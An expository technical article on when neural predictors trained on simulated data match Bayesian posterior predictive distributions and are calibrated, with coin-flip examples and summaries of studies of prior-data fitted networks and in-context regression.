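# Training predictors on Bayesian posterior predictive distributions: when is their uncertainty calibrated?

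## Posterior prediction, maximum likelihood and calibration

In Bayesian statistics, a posterior predictive distribution gives the probability of an unobserved outcome given the data already observed. To compute one, a statistician works out how probable each explanation is given the data. She then averages the explanations' predictions, weighted by those probabilities, instead of predicting from a single explanation. Pierre-Simon Laplace used a simple case of this method in the eighteenth century to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

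For most problems of practical size, the average covers far too many explanations to compute exactly. Machine learning researchers have therefore trained neural networks to output an approximation directly. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory behind this approach. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, where overconfidence is a hazard. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) consider a system that must judge an action when two explanations fit the evidence equally well but only one predicts harm. They want the system to report a probability that reflects both explanations, and they argue that ordinary training often leaves a network fully confident in just one.

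Whether training on posterior predictive distributions cures overconfidence depends on what is meant by several easily confused terms, especially "Bayesian", "maximum likelihood" and "calibrated". The example of a coin with unknown bias is enough to show how they differ.

### Three heads in a row

Suppose a mint makes coins whose bias θ, the chance of landing heads, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips one of these coins three times and gets three heads. How probable is heads on the fourth flip?

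The prior is the set of probabilities that hypotheses have before any data come in. Each value of θ is a hypothesis here, and the prior is uniform: p(θ) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. If the bias is θ, three heads in a row have probability θ³. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior and rescales the product so that it sums to 1. The result is the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses once the data D are in:

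p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

For three heads, p(D) is the integral of θ³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/4, so the posterior density is 4θ³. It is eight times as high at a bias of 1 as at a bias of 0.5. Even so, biases below 0.8 keep about 41% of the posterior probability, because three flips are not much evidence. The posterior predictive probability of heads averages θ over this density:

P(heads next | D) = ∫ θ p(θ | D) dθ = ∫ 4θ⁴ dθ = 4/5

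For r heads in n flips, the same calculation gives (r + 1)/(n + 2), which Dawid uses as his worked example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982).

Maximum likelihood instead selects the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. The likelihood of three heads, θ³, is largest at θ = 1. A prediction from this single best-fitting hypothesis is called a plug-in prediction, and here it gives heads a probability of 1.0 on the fourth flip, based on only three flips.

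Plugging in a single value of θ can give the wrong answer even when that value isn't extreme. The posterior mean, 0.8, gives the same probability of heads on the fourth flip as the posterior predictive does. But for heads on both of the next two flips, it gives 0.8² = 0.64, whereas averaging θ² over the posterior gives 2/3. The answers differ because heads on the fourth flip would be evidence about the coin and would raise the probability of heads on the fifth, but with θ fixed, that probability stays at 0.8.

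The difference between maximum likelihood and posterior predictive estimates shrinks as data accumulate. After 240 heads in 300 flips, maximum likelihood gives a probability of heads of 0.800 and the posterior predictive gives 0.798. The choice between them matters when there is little data relative to the number of plausible hypotheses.

### Scoring the two predictions

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened, so lower is better. The table uses natural logarithms, and its last column gives the average loss if 80% of such coins land heads next, which is the correct share for this mint. A third row shows the plug-in prediction with the obvious fix, a cap just below certainty.

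| Probability given to heads | Loss if heads | Loss if tails | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (plug-in) | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.99 (plug-in, capped) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 (posterior predictive) | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |

The plug-in prediction scores better than the posterior predictive if heads comes up, but its loss is infinite if tails comes up. Even the capped version has nearly twice the average loss of the posterior predictive.

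Log loss belongs to a family called proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a score S as proper if a forecaster whose real distribution for the outcome is Q can never expect to do better by announcing some other distribution P:

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

The score is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. For a coin that lands heads with probability q, forecasting p gives an expected log loss of −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), whose slope is zero only at p = q.

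Many reasonable-looking scores fail the test. One is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. When the true chance of heads is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.32 and stating 1.0 gives 0.20, so training on that score would push a predictor towards exaggerated probabilities. The best forecast is the same under all proper rules, but two imperfect forecasts can rank differently under different rules, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, so "lower loss" always means lower on a particular score.

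The log losses of a model's successive predictions add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset. Minimising total log loss is therefore the same as maximising likelihood, including when the model is a neural network.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the claims to which she gives probability p, a share p turn out true. Dawid's illustration is a weather forecaster: of the days for which he announces a 30% chance of rain, 30% should be wet. With q for the stated probability, and Y = 1 when the event happens,

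P(Y = 1 | q = p) = p

for every value p that the forecaster uses.

Suppose someone takes many coins from the mint, flips each three times, and records a prediction for the fourth flip. Under the uniform prior, the four possible counts of heads are equally common.

| Heads in three flips | Share of coins | Plug-in | Posterior predictive | Coins that land heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 0.20 | 20% |
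| 1 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.67 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 3 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 80% |

The bottom row is easy to check. A random coin gives three heads in a row with probability 1/4 and four with probability 1/5, so out of a million coins about 250,000 start with three heads, and about 200,000 of those, or 80%, go on to a fourth. The plug-in prediction is too extreme in every row. A common summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions with similar stated probabilities and averages the distance between stated probability and observed frequency across the groups, weighted by group size. It is 0.13 for the plug-in predictions and zero for the posterior predictive.

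Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. A person who ignores the flips and says 0.5 for every coin is also perfectly calibrated, since half of all fourth flips at this mint land heads. Dawid makes the same point about a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. These predictors differ in their average log loss, which is 0.69 for saying 0.5 every time and 0.59 for the posterior predictive after three flips. Someone who knew each coin's exact bias would still average 0.50, because the flip itself is random.

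Calibration justifies only limited trust in a prediction. In *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty*, a 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica argues that people who act on a calibrated prediction and nothing else cannot do better than to treat it as the true probability. People who know something more may do much better. Dawid himself warns about sequences in which one coin flip influences the next. In the extreme case, heads and tails strictly alternate. A forecaster who starts from the uniform prior and assumes independent flips settles close to 0.5 and is calibrated over the whole sequence, even though every flip is easy to predict. A single overall calibration figure can hide errors of this kind. Here, the error appears when we check only the flips that follow a head, because none of them land heads.

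### Why the posterior predictive is calibrated over its prior

The agreement between the last two columns of the table is no accident of coins, and the proof takes a few lines. Let nature draw θ from the prior, and let that θ generate both the data D and the next outcome Y. The posterior predictive probability is

q(D) = ∫ P(Y = 1 | θ) p(θ | D) dθ = P(Y = 1 | D)

where the second equality holds because, once θ is fixed, past flips carry no further information about Y. Now collect all the datasets for which q(D) equals some value p. The share of them that end in Y = 1 is the average of P(Y = 1 | D) over the collection:

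P(Y = 1 | q(D) = p) = E[ P(Y = 1 | D) | q(D) = p ] = E[ q(D) | q(D) = p ] = p

The argument requires that the hypotheses and data actually come from the prior and data-generating rule that the predictor uses, and that the predictor computes the average exactly.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes a test for inference software based on a closely related result. The test draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the inference program on the data, and records the true parameter's rank among the program's posterior samples. Over many repetitions, the ranks should be uniformly distributed. If they are not, the program is computing something other than the posterior.

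Approximations often fail this test by being too narrow. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) deliberately shrank the width of a correct posterior by a factor of three, and their procedure recovered a correction factor of about 3.1 from simulations alone. They then applied it to variational inference, a fast approximation, on the standard eight-schools problem about coaching effects. The intervals had to be roughly two and a half times wider to contain the true value at the stated rate. A neural network trained to imitate a posterior predictive distribution is also an approximation, so the guarantee applies only to the extent that the network's output is close to that distribution.

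### What the proof does not promise

Forecasts that are calibrated across the mint's coins need not be calibrated for any one coin. Suppose a fair coin lands heads three times. The posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.8, but the true probability is 0.5. Over many repetitions with fair coins, a quarter of the forecasts would be off by 0.3 in one direction or the other, and none of the four possible forecasts would be right. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) states the general rule that Bayesian inference is calibrated on average over the prior, but not in general for a single parameter value. The guarantee doesn't cover a set of only fair coins because selecting them takes knowledge that the forecaster lacks.

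Dawid shows that if the prior gives weight to every region of hypotheses, and the true process is among them, then under mild conditions the forecasts converge on the true probabilities as data accumulate. With enough flips of the fair coin, for example, (r + 1)/(n + 2) approaches one half.

If the prior is wrong, even more data may not correct the predictions. Suppose a predictor's prior allows only coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, but the actual coin has bias 0.4. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) tests small neural networks on this mismatch. A long run of flips fits 0.2 better than 0.8, so exact Bayesian updating becomes increasingly certain of 0.2. It keeps predicting heads 20% of the time, although heads comes up 40% of the time. More data doesn't reduce this error, which adds about 0.10 to the log loss per flip.

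Dawid's central theorem suggests that a predictor could not notice its own miscalibration. He calls a forecaster coherent if his probabilities obey the laws of probability, and he studies one who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Such a forecaster must give probability one to being calibrated in the long run, on any selection of days that he could have made in advance. Even if 80% of temperatures then land above his stated medians, he still gives the next one a 50% probability of doing so. Dawid regarded this as a serious problem for the theory, since no realistic forecaster is that certain of his own calibration. For trained predictors, evidence of a bad prior therefore has to come from a comparison with outcomes, made by someone who is willing to doubt the model as a whole.

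Cai and colleagues show that checking calibration only on hypotheses that the data favour is misleading, even if those are the hypotheses we care about. Suppose we draw new coins from the posterior after three heads, flip each three times, and forecast from the uniform prior again. Of the coins that repeat the three heads, 7/8 land heads next, while the forecast is 4/5. The forecast looks underconfident only because the test coins were drawn from a group that already tends to land heads. In the paper's own example, with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and one observation at 1, "correcting" this apparent fault makes a sound posterior overconfident, moving the estimate from 0.50 to 0.75 and shrinking the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61.

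### Maximum likelihood on many coins

Bengio and colleagues (2025) contrast the Bayesian approach with "ordinary ways of training neural networks", including maximum likelihood. They argue that when several explanations fit the data equally well, a learner can satisfy the usual objectives just as well by putting all its belief in one of them. This is right for a single coin and a single parameter, and the plug-in prediction of 1.0 is an example. But it is too broad a claim about maximum likelihood in general, because the result depends on what the network has to fit.

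Train a network on the whole mint instead. A program draws a bias from the uniform prior, simulates a sequence of flips, and hands the flips to the network without the bias. The network outputs a probability for each next flip, and training adjusts its weights to reduce log loss. Then the program draws another coin. With q(y | D) for the network's output, the average loss is

−Σ_D p(D) Σ_y p(y | D) log q(y | D)

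The bias θ doesn't appear because p(D) and p(y | D) are already averages over the simulated coins' different biases. For each D, the inner sum is an expected log loss. Log loss is strictly proper, so the sum is smallest when q(y | D) = p(y | D), the posterior predictive distribution. For example, with a million simulated coins, the network receives the input "three heads" about 250,000 times. Heads follows in about 200,000 of those cases, so the output that fits them best is 0.8, and the network can be trained towards it without having Bayes' rule programmed in.

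Ortega and colleagues ran this experiment with a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from flip to flip. It had 20 memory cells and trained on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten flips long. They plotted its memory states and found a lattice much like the one an exact program would use, where only the counts of heads and tails matter, so heads-then-tails leads to the same state as tails-then-heads. This resemblance is visual and does not measure the error in the predicted probabilities. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) applies the same objective to whole simulated datasets.

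The derivation assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that simulated examples are plentiful. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) states plainly that these conditions fail in practice, so a trained network only approximates the ideal. Ortega and colleagues note that accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, such as sequences longer than any in training, depends on how the network happens to generalise.

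The network above is both Bayesian and maximum likelihood, so that distinction is a poor way to sort learners. It is more useful to sort them by where their training data come from. Minimizing log loss on three flips of one coin moves the predictor towards the plug-in answer, while minimizing it on flips of a million coins moves the predictor towards the posterior predictive for that population of coins. The population acts as the prior, whether a researcher specified it in a simulator or it arose some other way, as with text that people have written.

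Learners also differ in the variable they predict. Suppose a witness announces each flip, always reporting heads correctly but calling half of all tails heads. After three heads that everyone saw, the chance that the next flip lands heads is 0.8, but the chance that the witness says "heads" is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Each number can be perfectly calibrated for its own event, but a user who takes 0.9 as the probability of heads is overconfident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposal on this distinction between what someone claims and what is true.

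The network's own weights are also uncertain. Many settings of them may fit the training data about equally well, and standard training returns only one. A network can therefore average properly over coins while relying on a plug-in estimate of its own weights. Bayesian neural networks average over weights as well, and Bengio and colleagues (2025) observe that most earlier work joining deep learning to Bayesian modelling took this approach. They plan instead to use a single network that represents a distribution over explanations of the world. With unlimited simulated data, uncertainty about the weights may matter little on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, settings that fit the training data equally well can disagree, and the output of a single network does not show this disagreement.

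Language models, networks trained on simulated datasets, and the proposed Scientist AI Predictor differ in the source of the data, the variable predicted, and the treatment of the weights.

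## Transformers trained on simulated tasks with a known answer

Simulated data offer the cleanest test of whether a network's predictions have the right amount of uncertainty. Whoever writes the simulator chooses the prior, and for some priors can compute the posterior predictive distribution separately and compare it with the network's output. Müller and colleagues named networks trained on such data prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs. Their PFNs are transformers, the architecture that language models also use. A PFN takes a whole dataset as input and returns a probability distribution for one further outcome.

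### The training loop

Suppose the tasks are yes-or-no classification problems. Training then repeats this routine:

1. Draw a task from the prior. A task is a rule that links inputs x to labels y, such as a small neural network with random weights.
2. Simulate a dataset by making up some inputs and letting the rule produce a label for each.
3. Hide one label. Give the network the other rows, D, together with the input x that belongs to the hidden label.
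4. Look up the probability q(y | x, D) that the network gave to the hidden label, and compute the log loss, −log q(y | x, D).
5. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce this loss, discard the dataset, and start again with a new task.

In practice, the program hides several labels at once and processes many datasets in parallel. It also varies the number of visible rows so that one network can handle datasets of different sizes. Müller and colleagues removed the part of the transformer that encodes the order of its inputs, because the order of independent rows carries no information. For numerical outcomes, their network divides the number line into intervals that are equally probable under the prior and predicts a probability for each.

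The weights stay fixed after training. A user feeds in a new dataset, and one pass through the network gives the prediction. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because a single large computation during training is reused for all later predictions.

The method's only requirement for the prior is that a researcher can draw samples from it. The standard alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), moves randomly between hypotheses, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. This requires a formula proportional to the posterior, which many simulators don't have.

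### What the loss measures

As with the coins, the average log loss is smallest when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, gives the cost of missing it. Write p for the posterior predictive distribution and q for the network's output, both for the same dataset D and input x:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y | x, D) log [ p(y | x, D) / q(y | x, D) ]

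The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If the correct probability is 0.8, an output of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.044, and an output of 0.99 has a divergence of 0.43.

The expected log loss on this dataset splits into two terms:

−Σ_y p log q = −Σ_y p log p + Σ_y p log (p / q)

The term −Σ p log p is the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution. Even a perfect predictor pays it, since the outcome is uncertain given the data. The remaining term is the KL divergence. Averaging over all the datasets and inputs that the simulator produces gives

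training loss = average entropy + E[ KL(p ‖ q) ]

Only the last term depends on the network. It is zero exactly when the network outputs the posterior predictive distribution for every dataset that the prior can generate, apart from cases of probability zero. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, call this term the amortization error.

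The training loss alone does not show how large the amortization error is. A loss of 0.45 could come from a perfect network on noisy tasks or a poor network on easy ones. Telling these apart requires knowing the entropy or computing the posterior predictive distribution another way.

The average also weights each kind of dataset by how often it appears in training. If one training dataset in a thousand has a particular size, and the network's average divergence at that size is 0.1, this adds only 0.0001 to the loss, so training does little to correct it. A network can therefore be very close to the posterior predictive distribution on average but noticeably further from it on a particular user's datasets.

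Müller and colleagues point out that PFN training cannot overfit the way maximum likelihood on a fixed dataset can. Each step uses fresh simulated data, so the network has no chance to memorise its examples. They conclude that more training "just improves performance and calibration". This holds on average over the prior, as long as the optimiser keeps making progress.

### Comparisons with exact answers

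Ortega and colleagues had already derived the corresponding result for sequences. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, by Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), tested it on ten prediction tasks with exact solutions, including tasks with coin flips, categories and normally distributed measurements. They trained small recurrent networks on sequences of 20 observations and summed the KL divergence from the exact prediction over all steps. Across 500 test sequences and ten training runs per task, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact predictors. Mikulik and colleagues warn that the match may not hold on harder tasks.

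Müller and colleagues moved from short sequences to datasets with many rows. They mainly tested their prior-data fitted network (PFN) on a Gaussian process, a prior over curves in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. When the settings of the Gaussian process are fixed, the posterior predictive distribution has an exact formula. The PFN's means and 95% intervals almost matched the exact ones, and its log loss on datasets of up to 2,000 points got closer to the optimum as it trained on more simulated datasets. When the settings were also uncertain, there was no exact formula, so the PFN was compared with a standard MCMC sampler. It had a lower log loss and ran at least 1,000 times faster.

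Later work measures how the gap depends on training and on the network. *SelectPFN* (2026) trains a network to infer which input variables affect an outcome, using a prior simple enough for a computer to enumerate every possible subset. The network's log loss exceeded the exact posterior's by 0.036 after 25,000 training steps, by 0.024 after 100,000, and by 0.016 in a larger network. Depth can matter even more than these changes. In one setting from *Learning Source Structure*, where the source's encoding is hidden from the predictor, the loss of two-layer transformers was still about 0.10 bits per symbol above that of exact Bayesian prediction after 1,024 symbols, compared with about 0.002 for eight-layer transformers.

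*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports near-perfect calibration for transformers but not for multilayer perceptrons of matched size, which have a simpler architecture. Its main measure compares the entropy of the network's prediction with that of the exact posterior, but the paper notes that equal entropies don't prove that the two distributions match. For example, if the correct probability of a binary outcome is 0.8, a prediction of 0.2 has the same entropy. The paper therefore also checks the KL divergence.

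Inputs longer than any in training are a harder case. *Universal priors* (2026) found that a transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator on the kind of data it was trained on. On inputs of other lengths, its outputs resembled a modified Bayes' rule that raises the likelihood to a power α, so each observation counts for more or less than it should.

### Measuring the gap on a harder prior

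Most of these tests use priors simple enough to solve. The PFNs that people apply to real tables train on much richer simulators, which build a random causal graph, pass noise through it, and keep some of the resulting variables as columns. No one can run MCMC on such a prior in practice, because the likelihood has no usable formula when some variables are hidden and the number of possible graphs is enormous.

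Hülskamp and colleagues argue that the evidence for PFNs was weaker than one would expect from their popularity. The earlier comparisons used few variables and small datasets. In some, the MCMC reference scored worse than the PFN, so it could not serve as a standard.

Their prior keeps a realistic source of inputs but replaces the rule that produces the labels with a Bayesian neural network. The network takes four features and has two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units. The simulator draws every weight from a standard normal distribution, runs the features through the network to get a probability, and draws a yes-or-no label with that probability. The features are either independent normal variables or columns with categories and correlations, generated by the causal simulator behind TabICLv2, an open PFN for tables. In both versions the likelihood has a simple formula, so MCMC works.

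For each test task, the researchers ran 24 MCMC chains. Each chain took 50,000 warm-up steps and then 10,000 sampling steps, and the researchers kept every tenth sample. The reference prediction averages over the resulting 24,000 sets of weights for a single dataset. Adding chains beyond about twelve hardly changed the prediction's log loss, which suggests that the reference had captured most of the variation that matters for prediction.

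They trained TabICLv2 networks from scratch on this prior, for 50,000 steps of 64 tables each. They then compared the networks with the reference on 512 tasks for each hidden width, with 4 to 4,096 labelled rows. The reference predicted slightly better, but the networks' log loss stayed close to the reference's across the whole range.

To judge the remaining error in individual predictions, Hülskamp and colleagues compared it with the divergence between the full reference and any one of its 24 chains. The networks had trained on tables of 16 to 4,608 rows, with row counts drawn either uniformly or log-uniformly. Log-uniform sampling favours small tables.

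| | Uniform row counts | Log-uniform row counts |
|---|---|---|
| PFN's divergence relative to a single chain's, 64 labelled rows | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |
| The same, 4,096 labelled rows | 5.5 times | 11 times |
| Predictions outside the range of all 24 chains, 4,096 labelled rows | over a third | about two thirds |

Large datasets were rare in training. The simulator used between 10% and 90% of each table's rows as labelled examples, which implies that only about 7 in 10,000 training tables had more than 4,000 labelled rows under the uniform scheme, and about 1 in 10,000 under the log-uniform one. The error at 4,096 rows is larger when training included that size less often, as expected from the weighting in the loss. But the log-uniform network also does worse at 64 rows, a size its training included more often, so rarity doesn't explain every result.

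The error is concentrated in a small share of inputs. With 1,024 or more labelled rows, the worst tenth of inputs accounted for over 80% of the total divergence, while the worst tenth of tasks accounted for a third at most. The worst inputs lie near the decision boundary, where the two labels are about equally likely. The 24 chains also differ most there, so at any single point it is hard to separate the PFN's error from error in the reference.

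Despite these errors, calibration was good. Hülskamp and colleagues compared predictions with the true label probabilities and computed a calibration slope, which is 1 when a predictor is neither overconfident nor underconfident on average. With 64 or more labelled rows, the slopes of both the PFN and the reference were within 0.03 of 1. As with any overall calibration figure, individual errors can cancel out in the slope. With large datasets, the PFN tended towards underconfidence, pulling predictions that should have been near 0 or 1 towards the middle. A separate experiment with numerical outcomes had a similar result. When the data had little noise, the posterior narrowed quickly as rows were added, but the PFN's median estimate lagged behind and its predictive distribution was wider than the reference's.

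The researchers also tested unusual inputs by stretching the normally distributed features by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3, while leaving the labelling rule unchanged. Since the simulator draws the rule's weights independently of the features, the correct answer is still the posterior predictive distribution under the original prior. The PFN's gap to the reference still widened with the stretch at every dataset size from 64 rows up. This error comes from the network's approximation, so a better prior over rules would not remove it.

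### Shared and removable error

No reference is available for a simulator as complicated as the one behind TabICLv2. Hülskamp and colleagues show that we can still measure part of the amortization error by training several networks with different random starting weights and different simulated data, then averaging their outputs.

Let q₁ to q_K be the networks' predictions for the same case, and q̄ their average. Then

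average of KL(p ‖ q_k) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + Δ

where Δ is the expected value, over outcomes drawn from p, of log q̄(y) minus the average of log q_k(y). Because the logarithm is a concave function, Δ is never negative, and it is zero only if the networks agree. It is the part of the error that averaging removes. The other term, KL(p ‖ q̄), is the error that the averaged prediction still has, so the networks share it.

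Take two networks and a case where the posterior predictive probability is 0.8:

| Outputs of the two networks | Averaged output | Mean error of the two | Shared | Removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 0.85 and 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0 |

In the last row, both networks are overconfident, but their outputs would be the same if the correct probability were 0.9 and both were right. Any measure of disagreement depends only on the outputs, so it cannot distinguish the two situations. Training the networks independently does not guarantee independent errors, because they have the same architecture, optimiser and simulator, and a kind of dataset that is rare in training is rare for all of them. If each network pulls confident predictions towards the middle on large datasets, their average will too.

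The part of the error that averaging removes is easier to estimate. On simulated test data, it equals the average log loss of the individual networks minus the log loss of their averaged prediction, which can be computed using only the simulated labels. Since the shared error cannot be negative, this difference is also a lower bound on the amortization error of a typical network. Without a reference, it is unknown how far the true error lies above that bound.

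Hülskamp and colleagues tested whether more simulated data makes the networks converge by varying the number of distinct training datasets while holding the number of training steps fixed. The error due to having a limited number of datasets fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number, as theory predicts, and dropped 30- to 50-fold over the range they tried. Disagreement between networks fell at first but levelled off beyond about 10,000 datasets. From there to the largest training sets, the share of cases in which two small TabICLv2 networks chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Bigger networks disagreed slightly less on simulated data, with a rate of 8.2% for networks with 9 million parameters compared with 9.4% for those with 1.5 million.

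These results qualify the claim that more training simply brings a PFN closer to the posterior. Even when training data is so plentiful that its quantity hardly matters, the probability a user receives still depends somewhat on the network's random initialization.

Researchers disagree about whether this variation between networks counts as uncertainty. Hülskamp and colleagues cite an objection by Fortini and colleagues, who call it a "category error" to look to a PFN's weights for uncertainty about the task. Hülskamp and colleagues reply that there are two levels of uncertainty. A posterior predictive distribution expresses the uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing the data, while disagreement between networks concerns how well any of them computes that distribution. Both matter to someone who has only one network's output.

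### How much averaging helps

Hülskamp and colleagues compared three ways of averaging predictions across networks. A deep ensemble uses networks trained separately from different random starts. IVON trains one network but learns a Gaussian distribution over its weights, then draws networks from that distribution. The third method starts an MCMC sampler, pSMILE, from each member of a deep ensemble and uses the networks it samples.

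The table shows the percentage improvement in the average log probability of the correct label on 30 real classification datasets with 1,000 labelled rows. Each method has a different baseline. Deep ensembles are compared with their average member, IVON with the single network at the centre of its distribution, and pSMILE with the deep ensemble it started from.

| Parameters | Deep ensemble | IVON, 64 draws | pSMILE, on top of the ensemble |
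|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 2 million | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 7.5 million | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 9 million | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

IVON does well only for the smallest network. IVON and each pSMILE chain explore weights close to a single solution, whereas the separate training runs in a deep ensemble reach solutions that behave differently. With 10,000 labelled rows, about ten times the largest table in training, deep ensembles still gained 1.8% to 2.8%, and IVON gained nothing. On real data, part of any gain may come from prior mismatch, the difference between simulated and real tasks, so these percentages do not measure amortization error alone.

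Averaging also helps full-size models, though less. The researchers trained eight TabICLv2 networks of 27.5 million parameters each, in three stages with progressively larger tables. On 170 real classification datasets, the ensemble's gain over its average member was 0.8% after every stage, even though each stage improved the members. After the last stage, averaging lowered the log loss from 0.362 to 0.359. Four networks gave about 85% of the gain of eight. Eight networks take eight times as much computation for each prediction, which is considerable for a gain of this size.

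The gain is spread unevenly across test rows. In the smaller TabICLv2 ensembles, rows that the networks predicted confidently contributed little, and a small fraction of rows accounted for much of the total gain. Hülskamp and colleagues think these rows are probably of kinds that the simulator rarely produces, which would explain why longer training and larger networks improve their predictions so little.

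## What a transformer learns when its training tasks are few

The simulator behind a PFN can produce a new task at every training step. Most other sources of training data contain a limited number of tasks and have no explicit prior. A network trained on such data still learns a prior. If it minimises log loss on sequences from a fixed list of tasks, the argument about the mint applies with the list in place of the uniform prior. The best possible output is the posterior predictive distribution of someone who is certain that every future task is on the list.

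### Two training coins and a fair one

The earlier example of a prior that allows only biases 0.2 and 0.8 could arise in this way. Suppose a network trains on equal numbers of these two coins and learns to give exactly the posterior predictive probability for the mix. A user then gives it 100 flips of a fair coin, with 55 heads and 45 tails. The likelihood ratio between the two biases is

(0.8⁵⁵ × 0.2⁴⁵) / (0.2⁵⁵ × 0.8⁴⁵) = (0.8 / 0.2)¹⁰ = 4¹⁰ ≈ 1,050,000

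The 0.2 coin has a posterior probability of about one in a million, so the network gives heads a probability of 0.799999, while the true probability is 0.5.

Neither bias fits the data well. A coin with bias 0.8 gives exactly 55 heads in 100 flips about once in 100 million attempts, whereas a fair coin does so about 5% of the time. But Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with nonzero prior probability, and here the fair coin has none.

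More flips do not help here either. Each head multiplies the odds by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives odds of around 10⁶⁰ to 1. Unless the two counts are exactly equal, which has a probability below 1%, the forecast is above 0.76 or below 0.24, and it can swing from one side to the other as the lead changes. *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009), a blog post, collects other cases in which well-behaved data and a harmless-looking prior lead to absurd conclusions.

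The same forecasts are perfectly calibrated on the training coins, because those coins come from the network's prior. A faithful posterior under a narrow prior is therefore calibrated on the training tasks but can be badly overconfident on new ones.

A network that failed to match this posterior might do better. The table compares this posterior's predictions with the posterior predictive under a uniform prior, (r + 1)/(n + 2). The last two columns give the average extra log loss on the 101st flip, relative to predicting with the coin's true bias.

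| Prior | Forecast after 55 heads in 100 | Extra loss, training coins | Extra loss, fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases 0.2 and 0.8 only | 0.80 | under 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The uniform prior gives slightly higher loss than the narrow prior on the two training coins and much lower loss on fair coins. Its average loss at this point is lower if more than about one coin in 40 is fair. Training on the two coins still favors the narrow prior, which has the lower training loss. Whether real networks ever depart from the narrow posterior is an empirical question.

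### A fixed list of regression problems

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. In-context learning is the general name for the way a PFN adapts to the examples in its input. Each task is a list of eight numbers, w, which turns an input x into an output y = w·x plus random noise. The network sees up to 16 pairs of x and y from one task and predicts each y from the pairs before it.

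The researchers drew a fixed list of M tasks from a normal distribution. Every training sequence used a task from the list with new inputs and new noise, so training repeated the same tasks many times but never repeated a sequence. They varied M up to 2²⁰, about a million, and compared the trained networks with two exact Bayesian predictors, which later work calls the memorising and the generalising predictor.

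The memorising predictor takes the list as its prior. It estimates w by averaging the tasks on the list, with weights that depend on how well each one fits the examples so far:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on those examples, and σ² is the noise variance. No predictor can have a lower average training loss.

The generalising predictor takes as its prior the normal distribution that produced the list. Its estimate is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls the weights towards zero:

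ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y is the vector of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This predictor is the best possible on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the memorising predictor. The network did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to beat the memorising predictor on new tasks, while its training loss rose above the achievable minimum. At 2¹⁵ training tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks.

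Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by increasing the amount of training data while keeping the list of tasks fixed. Below a point between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000, more sequences per task pushed the network towards memorising. Above it, more data moved the network closer to ridge regression, although one would expect it to encourage memorising there too. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the batch size or the number of training steps.

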